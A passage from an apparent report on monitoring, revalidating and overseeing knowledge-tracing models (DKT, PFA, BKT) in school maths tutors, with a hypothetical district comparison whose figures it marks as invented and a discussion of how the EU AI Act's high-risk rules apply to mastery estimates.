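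### Monitoring and revalidation

A model that has passed its tests can start making errors when the company adds questions, because a new question has no past answers from which to estimate its difficulty. The XGBoost model in *Stable and Faithful Explanations* treats the difficulty as missing and still makes a prediction. That is a sensible design, but a teacher who saw only the prediction wouldn't know that the difficulty was missing. A company could keep each new question from affecting mastery decisions until about 100 students have answered it. At that point, the margin of error on the question's success rate is at most about 10 percentage points.

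Monthly monitoring compares predictions with results. If a model predicts a 0.90 chance of success for each of 400 answers on a skill, about 360 should be correct. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.90 × 0.10) = 6, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 342 correct answers, or 85.5%. With only 25 answers, the same alarm would go off below 18, or 72%. Small errors on rarely practised skills will therefore go unnoticed for months.

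A more sensitive alarm would produce more false alarms. With 200 skills, an alarm set at two standard deviations would go off by chance about nine times a month, and staff would soon ignore it. Set at three, it would go off by chance about once every two months. Both limits should be somewhat wider in practice because several answers often come from the same student.

These comparisons cover only skills that students are still practising, so the tutor should also ask occasional questions about skills it has marked as mastered, as ALEKS does. Advancement coverage is also worth tracking because it shows immediately if a change has stopped most students from moving on.

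When a company replaces a model, it should run both versions on last term's records and compare their decisions. Suppose they differ on 600 of 10,000 decisions. In 500 of these, the new model would advance the student where the old one would continue practice, and in the other 100 it would do the reverse. Coverage would rise by 4 percentage points, but AUC might not change. The company can then test some of the students in those 600 cases to see which model was right.

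A network retrained on newer data needs this comparison and another later-term test. A different type of model also needs new thresholds, and every check for its intended use must be repeated. A new use needs new evidence even if the model stays the same. For example, if a school starts to count mastery estimates towards grades, last year's tests of exercise selection do not show whether the grades are fair.

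If a company replaces the model mid-term, students could also find that a skill marked as mastered on Friday is marked as unmastered on Monday, even though they haven't answered another question. Companies can avoid this by switching models between terms or by keeping the mastery decisions the old model has already made.

### Letting teachers overrule the tutor

A teacher who knows that a student can add decimals should be able to move that student on, and the tutoring system shouldn't reverse the decision after the next wrong answer. The teacher should also be able to send a student back for more practice. Students should be able to challenge an estimate themselves by asking for a short quiz, because quiet students and those in large classes may wait longest for a teacher to do it.

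Five questions can settle most cases. Suppose the pass mark is four correct answers, the slip rate is 0.10 and the guess rate is 0.20. If the answers are independent, students who know the skill pass with probability

0.90⁵ + 5 × 0.90⁴ × 0.10 = 0.92

By the same calculation, using the guess rate, students who don't know the skill would pass 0.7% of the time. On true-or-false questions, where the guess rate is 0.50, they would pass 19% of the time, so the quiz should ask students to type their answers.

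The company should record every override and how the student did afterwards. If students usually succeed after a teacher moves them on, the threshold may be too strict, although teachers probably choose the students they are most confident about. A lack of overrides proves little, because teachers may trust the model for good reason or may not have time to check it.

### Running a simple model alongside

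A company that adopts DKT can also run PFA on the same answers without using its predictions to make decisions. PFA takes almost no compute and is a useful comparison, as long as it is also given counts of past answers on other skills and some information about their order.

The simple model can also help detect problems. If the two models normally disagree on 8% of decisions and the figure jumps to 20% after a new unit goes live, something has probably gone wrong, though the jump doesn't show which model is at fault. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since a question filed under the wrong skill would cause errors in both models.

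If DKT fails during term, the tutor can switch to the simple model. This works only if the company has already set and tested a separate mastery threshold for the simple model.

### A district chooses between DKT and PFA

Suppose a school district with 12 middle schools uses a mathematics tutor that runs on PFA, and the company that makes the tutor offers to replace PFA with DKT. The district wants the tutor to choose exercises, show teachers which skills students have mastered, and determine when students move on.

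In Zhang and colleagues' data, which covered skills such as unit rates and percentages, most of DKT's lead over PFA had disappeared by the eighth attempt at a skill. DKT therefore looks most promising for choosing a student's first exercise on a new skill, and less promising for deciding when the student can stop practicing it. Its lead in AUC was also larger on fill-in-the-blank questions (0.068) than on multiple-choice questions with one right answer (0.041).

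The company trains both models on last year's records from nine of the schools. It sets each model's threshold so that both should give the same average amount of practice. In the autumn, it randomly assigns 1,200 students in the other three schools to a tutor running one model or the other. Three weeks after starting each of four skills, every student answers a check question outside the normal exercises, whether or not the tutor has let them move on. The results in the table are invented.

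| Result in the three schools | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, first attempt at a skill | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| AUC, eighth attempt | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Histories that fail the last-answer test | 0% | 6% |
| Average questions per skill | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Check questions correct, all students | 71% | 71% |
| Check questions correct, weakest quarter | 58% | 50% |

Based on these results, the district should let DKT choose the first exercise on a new skill, but only after the company has tried PFA with counts from other skills, which might work as well. The district should keep PFA for deciding when students move on. With DKT, students got the same amount of practice and the same average result as with PFA, but the weakest students did 8 percentage points worse. With 150 students per model in that group and four check questions each, the 95% interval for this gap is about 1 to 15 points, assuming a correlation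 of 0.2 between answers from the same student. The true gap could be small, but DKT offers no average gain that would justify the risk.

Reports to teachers should also keep using PFA for now, since a teacher would lose confidence in estimates that move in the wrong direction in 6% of cases. PFA predicts the chance of a correct answer, so the reports should use that phrase instead of "mastered" until the district has compared the estimates with a delayed test. The evidence does not yet justify using either model for grading.

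If the weakest students had scored 58% with DKT and 50% with PFA, the district should have chosen DKT to decide when those students move on, rather than keeping PFA for its simpler formula.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or programme, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

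The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how this would apply to tutoring systems. They distinguish formative assessment, which helps students while they learn, from summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. Intelligent tutoring systems and adaptive exercises are generally outside the high-risk class. Language apps that people use by choice are also generally outside it, unless they lead to a recognised certificate. But a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its end-of-unit reports to help set grades. A system that assesses whether a student should move up a grade or into a higher-level course is also high-risk.

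Whether a system that estimates mastery is high-risk therefore depends on how a school uses the estimate. Letting teachers overrule the system doesn't change its classification. The draft leaves final decisions about a student's level to school staff, but still treats the systems that advise them as high-risk because those systems could misclassify students.

It is less clear whether holding a student on one skill within a course is high-risk. The draft lists "progression to more advanced content" as one possible result of evaluating learning outcomes, which could describe any mastery threshold. But it also excludes tutoring systems from the high-risk class, so the more natural reading is that blocking entry to next year's course is high-risk and extra practice on decimals is not.

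A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if the system does only a narrow task, such as averaging marks. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. A knowledge tracing model predicts how an individual student will perform, so a company whose model feeds into grades could hardly rely on the exemption.

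The guidelines are not binding, even once final. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for these educational uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing PFA with DKT in a system that informs grades might well count as a significant change.

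Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act doesn't say how to measure the accuracy of a mastery estimate, so a company might report only its AUC for predicting students' next answers. Official technical standards could eventually be more specific. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one standard had appeared by then, and it covers companies' quality management.

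Before using a high-risk system, some organisations, including public bodies such as state schools, must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Schools will have to update the assessment if relevant details change, so they have a legal reason to track model replacements.

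Two parts of the amended Act also matter for ordinary tutors. Companies and schools must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI systems they use. They may also process sensitive data, such as students' ethnicity, to look for bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. This could let a company check advancement decisions for bias against groups it could not otherwise identify.

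Krivich and colleagues cite the Act as a reason to make deep models easier to interpret, which only 11.9% of the studies in their review tried to do. The Act's high-risk rules probably won't apply to a tutor that only guides practice, so the better reason in that case is that teachers need to understand the estimates.

### Whether these demands favour older models

BKT reached classrooms without most of these checks. Many platforms still advance students after a few correct answers in a row and have never tested that rule against a delayed exam. If only deep models must pass ten checks, companies may keep a worse model because it came first. Students would then do needless practice or move on with gaps in what they know.

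This is a good objection to testing only the new model, but not to the checks themselves, which depend on what a model is used for rather than its type. Beck and Chang's ordinary BKT fit would also have failed them, because it would never have stopped practice on the word "twist". Years of use are evidence for a model only if someone measured the results.

It is still fair to treat BKT and DKT differently in some ways. A developer can confirm that BKT passes the last-answer test by looking at its guess and slip rates, but testing DKT requires running thousands of altered histories. BKT also needs to be checked for absurd parameters, a check that wouldn't make sense for DKT.

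Cost is a more serious difficulty, especially for small companies. Matching the checks to each use helps, because a company can start by letting a deep model choose exercises and collect evidence for harder decisions as it goes. If neither model passes the checks for holding students back, the tutoring system can recommend more practice and leave the decision to the teacher.

EU law gives older systems an advantage, since many of those on the market before December 2027 can avoid the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A school district can correct for this in its contract by requiring the same test results for the model it already has as for a new one.
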